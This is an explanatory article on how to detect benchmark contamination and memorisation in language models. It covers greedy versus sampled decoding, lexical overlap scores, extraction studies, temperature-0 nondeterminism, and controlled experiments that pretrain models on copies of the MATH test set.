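# Overlap between greedy model outputs and reference answers as evidence of memorisation

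## Greedy decoding, overlap scores and what counts as recall

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with published answers. The models learn mostly from web text, and benchmarks are on the web too, so their questions and answers often end up in the training data. A model can then get an item right by reproducing the published answer, and its score stops measuring the skill the benchmark was meant to test. Researchers can look for this by measuring how much of the wording in the model's output matches the published answer. A long, close match suggests that the model has memorised the answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how the output was generated and how often models that never saw the answer produce equally close matches.

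### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters such as common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. It computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and these logits are converted into probabilities. A decoding rule then determines which token is added to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

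Under greedy decoding the rule is to take the most probable token every time. The usual alternative draws a token at random, and a setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write the probability of drawing token v as

exp(y(v) / T) / Σ exp(y(u) / T)

where y(v) is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them and a lower one sharpens them: two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1 have 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Many systems also limit the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

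### Contamination, recall and generalisation

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) describe two ways it happens. A developer may train on the dataset's official file, which is fairly easy to prevent, or on copies that other people have posted online, which they call nearly impossible to control.

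A model can answer an item by recall, reproducing stored training text, or by generalisation, using a method that also works on items it has not seen. A contaminated model can do either, and a short answer alone does not show which it did. If a word problem about a train has the answer 40, a model that has memorised the answer and a model that divides distance by time both write "40". A worked solution of 150 words is more informative, because it could be worded in many ways and a model that solves the problem has no particular reason to match the published wording. The evidence therefore usually concerns solutions and question texts, and seldom final answers.

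*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes completing a text from extracting training data. Anyone can observe a model completing a text, but calling it extraction also requires proof that the text was in the training set, and researchers dispute even what "in the training set" should mean.

### What greedy decoding exposes, and what it hides

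Suppose a reference solution is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.6. No other token can have a probability above 0.4, so greedy decoding picks the reference token every time and reproduces all 50. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces them with probability 0.6^50, or about 8 in a trillion. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when its probability is only modestly higher than the alternatives, so even loosely stored text can come out word for word. The decoding rule matters much less for firmly stored text. At 0.99 per token, sampling reproduces the 50 tokens about 60% of the time.

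Greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a training passage, and its next 36 greedy tokens matched the passage. At the 37th, the training token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output drifted away from the passage. With the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every later training token first. With top-k sampling (k = 40, temperature 1), the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

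The training passage as a whole was more probable than the greedy output. This can happen because greedy decoding compares single tokens, not whole sequences. For example, if token A has probability 0.55 and token B has 0.45, greedy decoding picks A. But if the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the sequence through B is more probable overall (0.41 against 0.28).

### Scores for overlap

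Common overlap scores give quite different figures when comparing the ten-word reference "The train leaves the station at noon and travels north" with the twelve-word output "The train leaves the old station at noon and then heads south".

| Score | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0; over a benchmark, the share of identical outputs | 0 |
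| Two-word overlap (n-grams, n = 2) | Share of the reference's two-word runs that also occur in the output | 6 of 9, or 0.67 |
| Four-word overlap (n-grams, n = 4) | The same for four-word runs | 2 of 7, or 0.29 |
| Match by position | Share of reference positions where the output has the same word | 4 of 10, or 0.40 |
| Edit distance | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other | 4 |
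| ROUGE-L (F1) | Longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.73 |
| BLEU | Share of the output's runs of one to four words that occur in the reference | 0.42 |

The table counts words. Most memorisation studies count tokens, and the arithmetic is the same.

For ROUGE-L, the shared sequence is "the train leaves the station at noon and", eight words with a gap where the output inserts "old". Precision is the share of the output that this sequence covers, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference that it covers, 8/10 or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. Recall in this sense is unrelated to memory. A model can score high without any stored text if the reference is short and the output long, so "ROUGE-L recall" is a clearer term than "recall" alone.

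BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the output's word runs that also appear in the reference. The shares for runs of one, two, three and four words are 8/12, 6/11, 4/10 and 2/9, and their geometric mean is 0.42. A penalty lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference, but it does not apply here.

To compare edit distances across texts of different lengths, Liu and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the longer text. The pair above scores 4/12, or 0.33, and identical texts score 0.

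The choice of score matters most when an output departs from the reference partway through. Exact match gives the Pythia output a zero, as it would gibberish. By edit distance, the output differs from the training passage in only 16% of its tokens, which looks much more like memorisation. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a graded positional score. The model gets 32 tokens of a training sequence, and the score is the share of the next 32 greedy tokens that match the true continuation. This gives partial credit to an output that follows the training text only partway. But a single extra token, such as "old" in the example, shifts every later token out of position, so the score drops even where the wording is unchanged.

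Lexical scores do not measure meaning. A solution that copies the reference but gives the final answer as 21 instead of 12 is wrong, yet it scores close to 1, while a correct solution that uses another method scores low. A study of overlap is therefore at best indirect evidence about accuracy, and vice versa.

### The origin of the test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the greedy completion test in the form that much later work has adopted. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a passage of k tokens directly followed by s, and the model produces s when prompted with that passage under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of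 context.

The study tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages of up to 500 tokens from its training set, the Pile. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each passage (about 127 characters on average) and passed if it wrote those 50 exactly. The study therefore measured verbatim overlap with known training text, not benchmark accuracy.

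The share of extractable passages grew log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length, meaning that multiplying any of these by a fixed factor added a roughly constant number of percentage points. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The share also rose as the number of copies increased from 2 to about 900. Extraction was rare but still occurred for passages with only a few copies, so removing duplicates reduces extraction without eliminating it. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of context and 65% when prompted with 450.

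The trends are more useful than the absolute rates, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled the sample with heavily duplicated text. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. The effect of prompt length is a problem for benchmarks, since many test questions are only a few dozen tokens long and a prompt that short may not elicit text the model has stored.

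### Overlap as a likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues had access to the training set and tested what the model would reproduce from it. Someone who suspects contamination usually has to infer from the output what was in a training set that only the developer can inspect. They also need to estimate how often a model would complete such passages correctly without having seen them, since any fluent model will complete some.

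Carlini and colleagues also measured that number, by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, a model family of similar size trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. The passages it got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, which is good evidence that larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages because they memorise more, not just because they are better at predicting text in general.

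The 6% is a clean baseline, the overlap one finds where recall is impossible or nearly so. It belongs in the denominator of a ratio:

P(overlap, if the model saw the text) / P(overlap, if it did not)

Overlap is evidence of recall only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1. With 40% and 6%, it is about 6.7. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a 20% prior probability that the model had seen a passage rises to about 63% after a verbatim completion. On these figures, a failed completion is much weaker evidence. Its ratio is 60/94, or about 0.64, which lowers the same prior only from 20% to 14%.

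GPT-2 is an imperfect stand-in for a GPT-Neo that never saw the passages. Its training data may have included some of them, which would make 6% too high, or may have contained less text of the kinds in the Pile, which would make 6% too low. Multiplying the ratio across a hundred items would also wrongly treat them as independent. If a benchmark's solutions follow a fixed template, a model that has learned the template will match on many items at once. The ratio is direct evidence of exposure but only indirect evidence of recall, because a model that saw an item in training may still solve it rather than recall it. On the figures above, up to 6 of the 40 points are completions that the model would probably have produced without having seen the passages.

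Golchin and Surdeanu give an example of an exact match that is weak evidence of recall. It comes from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first part of the item describes a cat that a dog has chased up a tree, and ends "It waited at the top." The reference for the second part is "The cat waited at the top." GPT-4 reproduced the reference word for word when the prompt named the dataset and asked for an exact match. However, replacing "It" with "The cat" gives the same six words, so a model that never saw the item could easily produce them too. Without the dataset's name in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a fifteen-word sentence that contains five of the six reference words in order, which gives a ROUGE-L recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.48.

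Their method uses a prompt without the dataset's name as a baseline. It compares average overlap with and without the name on ten items, and flags contamination if the named prompt does significantly better. But the two prompts in this example also differ in whether they ask for an exact match, and asking for one could raise overlap by itself.

### What a single greedy output misses

A greedy test returns yes or no for something that varies by degree. Hayes and colleagues replace it with a probability. Let p_z be the chance that one random sample reproduces the reference exactly. All of n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the chance of at least one success reaches p when

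n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the Pythia passage with p_z = 0.162, four samples give a better than even chance of seeing the text at least once, and 14 give a 90% chance. Calculating p_z doesn't require sampling, only feeding the model the reference and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula to diffusion language models, using each token's probability at the step when the model recovers it.

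Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence inside the Pile, and had the models generate the next 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract 9.04% with enough tries. For Pythia 12B, the shares were 3.07% and 16.07%. The gap also widened with the number of copies in the training data, so the greedy test undercounts most, in absolute terms, for large models and often-repeated text.

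The greedy rate can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at any given number of samples and level of p.

Carlini and colleagues had concluded that the decoding rule made little difference, because beam search, which keeps many candidate sequences and returns the most probable, extracted only slightly more than greedy decoding. The two findings are compatible because beam search still returns one answer per prompt, so a stored text appears only if it is more probable than every other candidate. Repeated sampling can also produce a less probable stored text, provided it is likely enough to appear in one of the samples.

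The greedy rate overstates how much text someone who draws few samples would extract. With Pythia 2.8B, the sampled rate takes more than 17 samples per passage to match the greedy rate at p = 0.5, and more than 169 at p = 0.999. Loosely stored text, with a probability of 0.6 per token, fits this pattern because greedy decoding reproduces it in one attempt and sampling hardly ever does.

With enough samples, a model might reproduce any passage by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia had not seen. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 samples per passage, 0.3% of the unseen emails counted as extractable, against 4.4% of the Enron passages, a likelihood ratio of about 15. The baseline is not perfectly matched, because spam differs from office correspondence, but below 50,000 samples the rate on unseen text was effectively zero even at p = 0.1. Chance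 reproduction of 50 tokens is rare enough to ignore at any number of samples that a benchmark study would draw.

### When temperature 0 gives more than one output

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, although in principle it is deterministic, because computers round numbers. Rounding means that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on conditions the user does not see.

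*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different completions when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They differed because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, affects the order in which numbers are added. After the researchers rewrote the routines to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

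Number formats and hardware have similar effects. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The two formats gave different greedy outputs on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. For one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of the prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also varied across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, though much less with 32-bit numbers.

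Du and colleagues also found where outputs first diverged. In the small model TinyLlama, the median gap between the two highest logits at that point was about 0.00001, and in half of the cases the two tokens were exactly tied. Where outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. After one token changes, the model predicts every later token from a different text, so the outputs continue to diverge.

Rounding can hide a match between an output and its reference, but it is unlikely to produce 50 matching tokens by accident. In the example of 50 tokens at a probability of 0.6 each, the nearest rival can have at most 0.4, so the logit gap is at least about 0.41. Du and colleagues put the typical rounding disturbance of a logit in TinyLlama at 0.026, so rounding would hardly ever break that recitation, let alone one with higher token probabilities. Where two tokens nearly tie, however, rounding can push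 the output off the reference, and a study that runs each item once will record no match. Running borderline items several times and stating the number format would solve most of this problem.

### Temperature 0 on hosted models

All of this assumes that the tester can use greedy decoding. That is still possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but mostly not with the leading hosted models.

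OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests unless reasoning effort, which is how much working a model does before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot set their temperature to 0. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. Token probabilities are also available only when reasoning effort is "none", and p_z cannot be calculated without them.

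Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out and warns that some values return an error. For the preceding version, Claude Fable 5.1, any temperature other than the default fails, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many providers. Anthropic's models also reject prefilling, in which the user writes the opening words of the model's reply. Prefilling would be the most direct way to give a model the first half of a text to continue. Without it, a tester can only ask for the continuation in the user's message.

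Google Cloud's older documentation still describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic". In *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, Vincent Schmalbach reports, citing Google's migration guide, that these two newer models accept requests that include a temperature but the setting has no effect. Because the request returns no error, an experimenter who sets the temperature to 0 could easily mistake the reply for greedy output.

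## Models pretrained on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set

Researchers who train a model choose its training data, so they can measure how often a model that never saw a published answer still closely matches it. Outsiders can only estimate this. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with a known number of copies of the MATH test set, then tested the models on the same problems.

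The MATH test set contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The study measures accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, and cross entropy, which reflects how much probability a model assigns to the published text. It does not measure lexical overlap, so its evidence of recitation is indirect.

### Counted copies

The models use the architecture of Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, but not its weights. Training started from random weights, so no model had been exposed to MATH beforehand. The five model sizes ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently, which comes to about 0.7 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 6.9 billion for the largest.

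The pretraining data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, shuffled into a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. Models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens, so each copy replaced an equal amount of web text. If the copies had been added on top of the web text, the contaminated models would also have trained for longer, making it impossible to separate the effect of the copies from that of the extra training.

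The same number of copies makes up a larger share of the training data for smaller models. If a problem and its solution average 300 tokens, one copy of the test set is 1.5 million tokens. For the largest model, one copy would then be 0.02% of the training data, 100 copies would be 2%, and 3,162 copies would be 69%. For the smallest model, one copy would be 0.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored answers with Math Verify, a program that checks whether a final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference. They found a fault in the Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program from the research group EleutherAI. The harness stripped the formatting that Math Verify needs to find the reference answer, so even the benchmark's own solutions scored only about 70%. This matters especially for work on recall, because a model that recited every solution perfectly would have appeared to fail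 about 30% of the problems. The fault affected versions before 0.4.8, which was released in August 2025, so older MATH scores produced with both programs may be too low.

### Scores under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set score close to uncontaminated models. Scores jump at about 100 copies and then reach nearly 100%. Larger models score higher at a given number of copies, even though those copies make up a smaller share of their training data.

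A gradual improvement in the ranking of single tokens can produce a jump like this in accuracy, because a recited solution usually has to be free of errors to the end to yield the right answer. If the reference token ranks first at 98% of positions, and errors are independent, greedy decoding reproduces a 200-token solution without error only 2% of the time. At 99.9% of positions, it does so 82% of the time. A score near the baseline at 10 copies therefore does not mean that 10 copies had no effect on the model.

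The pattern differs from the log-linear growth that Carlini and colleagues found. They pooled many kinds of passages from a natural corpus and checked only 50 generated tokens for each. Here, each model's training data contained the same number of copies of every test item, and the comparison covered the whole solution.

### Reworded problems and changed numbers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics by giving them altered versions of the MATH problems. One version reworded the problem, and another changed its numbers so that the published answer no longer applied. Accuracy on both was between 0.00% and 0.04% (2 problems in 5,000) at every dose reported.

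Models that answered nearly every problem in its published form answered almost none of them in another form, so their scores came from recall rather than a method that works on new problems. Uncontaminated models of this size cannot solve MATH problems, so a correct answer from a model this small was almost certainly memorised.

If a model can solve most MATH problems unaided, its accuracy on the original problems cannot show whether it was contaminated. Altered problems still help, but the results are harder to interpret for such a model. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) points out that simple alterations leave the solution steps unchanged, so a model that has memorised a worked solution could follow the same steps with the new numbers. Its hard variants change each problem so that the original method is no longer enough. These variants also require harder mathematics, so accuracy could fall because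 of the added difficulty as well as memorisation. Attributing the fall to memorisation would require giving the same test to an uncontaminated model of similar ability.

### What the loss implies about overlap

Cross entropy, or loss, is more similar to overlap than accuracy is. Researchers compute it by feeding the model the published text and averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token at each position. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

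At 3,162 copies, the largest model had a loss of about 0.001 per token, except late in the longest solutions. Greedy decoding always picks a token with a probability above 0.5. Each token at or below 0.5 adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average of 0.001 allows at most one such token in about 690. Greedy decoding would therefore reproduce at least 70% of 200-token solutions word for word. Overlap with the reference must have been very high in this model, although the study reports no overlap score.

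Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to the loss at each dose. In laws of this type, the loss is a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of training compute:

loss ≈ constant + a / (compute)^b

The constant is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Its fitted value at 0 copies is 3.594, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 2.7% for the correct token. At 316 copies it is 0.0347, which corresponds to about 96.6%.

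The most surprising result is that models reached a loss below 3.594 with only one copy of the test set in their training data. According to the fitted scaling law, an uncontaminated model could not reach a loss that low with any amount of compute.

The fit does not fully justify the term "irreducible", however. The value is extrapolated from five models that span a tenfold range in size and are all far smaller than the models people use. The models were trained on general educational web pages and tested on competition mathematics, so part of the 3.594 reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of text. More mathematics in the training data would presumably lower it without any contamination. The result does show that one copy of the test set lowers the loss by more than extra compute could on that web text, but not that a large, clean model must have a higher loss on MATH than a small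 one that saw the test set once.

### Whether one exposure is enough

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that models do not memorise a text word for word after one exposure, and that apparent cases are probably illusions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their single-copy result contrasts with this earlier work, and they leave the explanation open.

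Their experiments started from checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the Pythia models. From one checkpoint they trained two copies on the same data, but added a set of new passages to one copy's data at a chosen frequency. The other copy served as a control. They took the passages, 100 sequences of 256 tokens, from web pages published after the Pile was collected. To measure memorisation, they gave the model excerpts of 8 to 64 tokens, let it continue greedily for 64 tokens, and recorded the longest run that matched the passage from the first generated token onwards.

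For the single-exposure test, the researchers put a passage into the first batch of training data and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps. The match was longest 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, but even then the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens (± 3.7) with 128 sequences per batch. Larger batches shortened the match, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 sequences per batch. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens into random order, the model reproduced about 5 tokens.

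Pythia completes some passages word for word although they seem to occur only once or a few times in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had apparently memorised, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share | Why the model can complete the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text follows a fixed form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
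| Variation | 21% | The training data contains other versions that differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a number sequence or a repetition |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives an example from a list of medical abbreviations. Given a prompt ending in "SGOT", the model correctly writes "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and continues with the next entry. The sequence occurs once in the Pile, but an earlier checkpoint that had not yet been trained on it produced the same continuation, so the exact match is not evidence that the model memorised the passage.

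The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model can give every token of a text a somewhat higher probability, and so lower its loss, without ranking the right token first often enough to recite a sentence. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which one copy lowered the loss but greedy accuracy hardly changed until well above 10 copies. Neither study shows a model reciting a long, unpredictable text after one exposure.

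"One copy" also means something different in each. Huang and colleagues count exposures to a single passage. A copy of the MATH test set contains 5,000 items that share a format, notation and style of argument, and a model can learn these shared features without storing any single item. The 2026 study *soft contamination* gives some support for this, reporting that fine-tuning on duplicates of benchmark items raised scores by up to 22 percentage points on unseen items from the same benchmark. The gain was shallow and did not usually extend to related benchmarks, but it did not come from recalling single items.

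An experiment could separate these effects by training a model on only part of a benchmark. *LeakScale* (2026) does this with pairs of adapters (small sets of added weights) trained on opposite halves of a benchmark, so that each half is a clean baseline for the model trained on the other. If Schaeffer and colleagues had withheld half of the test problems, the loss on that half would have shown how much of the single-copy effect came from learning what MATH solutions look like.

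The paper also suggests that memorisation may depend on the amount of repeated text relative to the size of the corpus. Its models trained on at most 6.9 billion tokens, so even one copy of the test set was a noticeable share of the training data.

### How much of a recited text is stored

In later experiments, Huang and colleagues inserted passages at the same frequency into training from early and late checkpoints. Later checkpoints, which predict text better, memorised longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Natural text was also easier to memorise than shuffled text in all but one comparison. The MATH study's threshold of about 100 copies, found in models with at most 344 million parameters, is therefore probably too high for a larger, better-trained model.

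A better model may need fewer exposures because it has less to store. When given the correct preceding text, a copy of a 160-million-parameter model trained without the inserted passages predicted about 25% of the tokens that the model trained on them had reproduced. A small overlap is therefore hard to interpret, because ordinary text prediction can account for some matching tokens.

The group then tested which parts of a prompt a recitation depends on. They replaced the model's internal state at one position with the state from an unrelated text and checked whether the next token changed. In the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much", changing the state at the characters' names could stop the model from producing "thank". The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", so the model needed no stored link between the names and that word.

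Recitation can survive changes to the prompt. According to Stanford AI Lab, the model still completed the sentence the same way when the prompt moved the family from number four to number twenty-one and renamed it Slytherin. This limits what the rewording test can show in larger models. If accuracy collapses on reworded problems, as it did in the MATH study, the model was reciting. If accuracy holds up, the model may have solved the problems, or it may have recited the original solutions despite the new wording. Changing the numbers is a better test here because reciting the original solution then gives the wrong answer.

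### Fresh data and fine-tuning

Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that overtraining on fresh text reduces the effect of a given number of copies of the test set.

*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper from the same group, proposes an explanation for why scores rise with the number of copies in controlled experiments, even though Bordt and colleagues found little or no effect in heavily overtrained models. It proposes that memorisation depends on capacity, meaning the number of parameters, and on incentive, meaning how much the model can lower its training loss by memorising the test data. On this account, the effect of contamination depends on the benchmark's share of all training tokens rather than the number of copies.

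If the benchmark makes up a share s of the training data, and memorising it lowers the loss on it from about 3.6 to nearly 0, the average training loss falls by about 3.6 × s. At 300 tokens per item, 100 copies make up 2.2% of the largest model's data, and memorising them lowers the average loss by 0.08. If the developer trains on ten times as many tokens without adding copies, the reduction shrinks to 0.008. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, it would be about 0.0005 for the same 100 copies. So we can infer little about the effect of copies found in a training set from their number unless we also know the size of the set and of the model.

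Schaeffer and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specific dataset, using MATH's separate training set. This raised test scores at low contamination but lowered them at high contamination. The researchers attribute the drop to the new solutions overwriting the memorised ones.

They suggest that a fall in test accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore be a good sign, showing that a model has lost contaminated answers. But fine-tuning can also damage genuine abilities, so a test for contamination would need to check that the score falls on the suspect benchmark and stays about the same on equally difficult problems that the model cannot have seen.

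A lower score does not prove that the text is gone, either. Huang and colleagues applied three methods of removing memorised text to a small GPT-Neo model, then varied the prompts by moving the starting point or replacing single words. With the varied prompts, the model produced 10 to 15 more tokens of the memorised text on average. For two of the methods, one of them a form of fine-tuning, the share of passages it reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Part of the rise reflects the number of attempts, since the researchers took the best result from about 1,000 prompts per passage, but the model still retained more than half of the passages that were supposed to have been removed.

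### The chance of sampling a whole solution

A model reciting a long solution has many chances to deviate from it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a survival process, in which the output has to keep matching the reference text at each token.

The chance of sampling a reference solution of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is the p_z of Hayes and colleagues. Because the loss at position t is L(t) = −ln p(t), the product becomes a sum in the exponent:

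P(T) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T) = exp(−[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)])

For most model sizes and doses, the average loss at position t followed the formula

L(t) ≈ E + A / t^α

E is the part of the loss that remains however much of the text has gone before. A is the size of the additional loss at the start, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as the text gets longer. These are properties of positions in a text, so this E is not the irreducible error of the scaling law above. Replacing the sum by an integral from 1 to T gives the survival formula:

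P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

Each further token is another chance to diverge from the reference answer, but a longer stretch of correct text makes the next token easier to predict. Which effect is stronger depends on E and α, and the researchers distinguish three regimes. The table uses A = 0.5 throughout.

| Regime | E | α | P(100) | P(400) | As T grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
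| Exponential decoherence | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10^−18 | Falls to 0 exponentially |
| Brittle memorisation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 6 × 10^−9 | Falls to 0, more slowly than an exponential |
| Brittle memorisation, at its upper limit | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Falls to 0 as 1/√T |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.39 | Levels off at 0.37 |

Without meaningful contamination, E is above 0 and dominates, so every token carries a fixed risk and long solutions become practically impossible to reproduce. At intermediate doses E is close to 0 but α is at most 1. The risk per token then shrinks too slowly for its sum to stay finite, so the chance of completing a solution still goes to 0 as its length grows. At high doses α exceeds 1 and the sum converges. For α = 1.5 the exponent becomes −(1 − 1/√T), which is −0.9 at 100 tokens and never goes below −1, so P stays above e^−1, or about 0.37.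 "Deterministic" is a strong word for this, since most samples in the example still fail. They fail early, however, and an output that matches the solution for the first hundred tokens will probably match the rest.

The integral slightly understates the risk at the first few tokens. Summing the 100 terms exactly gives 0.00009 instead of 0.0001 for α = 0.5, and 0.30 instead of 0.41 for α = 1.5, but the regimes are the same.

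A larger problem is that the fitted curve describes the average loss at each position, and later positions average over only the longer solutions. Just 100 of the 5,000 sequences reach token 800. In the largest and most contaminated models, the loss rises again at such late positions, which the researchers attribute to long solutions being harder to memorise. The smallest uncontaminated model also departs from the formula, probably because it makes poor use of long contexts. P(T) is best understood as a description of a typical solution in a given model, not as a prediction for any one problem.

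### Why greedy decoding can hide a weak memory

The survival formula applies to sampling, whereas greedy decoding reproduces the reference answer if the reference token ranks first at every step. For sampling, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts a text as extractable if p_z reaches a chosen threshold, and describes 0.001 as a very conservative threshold.

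The brittle example in the table, with α = 0.5, passes the greedy test but misses this threshold. Its first token has a loss of 0.5, or a probability of 0.61. The probability rises to 0.78 by the fourth token and 0.95 by the hundredth. Because every token has a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding reproduces all 100. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces them about once in 8,000 attempts.

Temperature connects the two cases. In Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the gap between the logit of the memorised token and those of its rivals grows in proportion to α × ln t as the text gets longer. Dividing the logits by the temperature divides this gap as well, so the exponent becomes approximately

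α_eff ≈ α / temperature

A model with α = 0.8 is in the brittle regime at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 its effective exponent is 1.6, which puts it in the lock-in regime, and the exponent grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. The same stored text can therefore appear brittle or locked in depending on the temperature the tester chooses.

The approximation holds only while the reference token ranks first. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that temperature does not change the ranking of tokens. If the reference token ranks second at some position, lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to choose it. At temperature 0, the survival formula no longer gives a smooth curve, because the chance of reproducing a given text is either 1 or 0.

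### Temperature and solution length in the experiment

The measured scores fell steeply as temperature rose. With 1,000 copies of the test set, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the score by a factor of up to 40. With 10 copies or fewer, the factor was about 2, but those scores were already close to the baseline and had little room to fall. Across the six temperatures tested, scores in many configurations dropped from near 100% to below 1%. A 40-fold drop from 100% would leave 2.5%, so the scores below 1% must come from temperatures above 1 or from models that started lower.

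The theory predicts that models trained on the most copies should withstand sampling best, since they should be closest to lock-in. But the largest fall occurred at 1,000 copies, which suggests that at least some of those models were still in the brittle regime, where reference tokens ranked first by modest margins. Highly contaminated models also start with higher scores, so their scores can fall further. The factor of 40 is a maximum and does not describe every model size.

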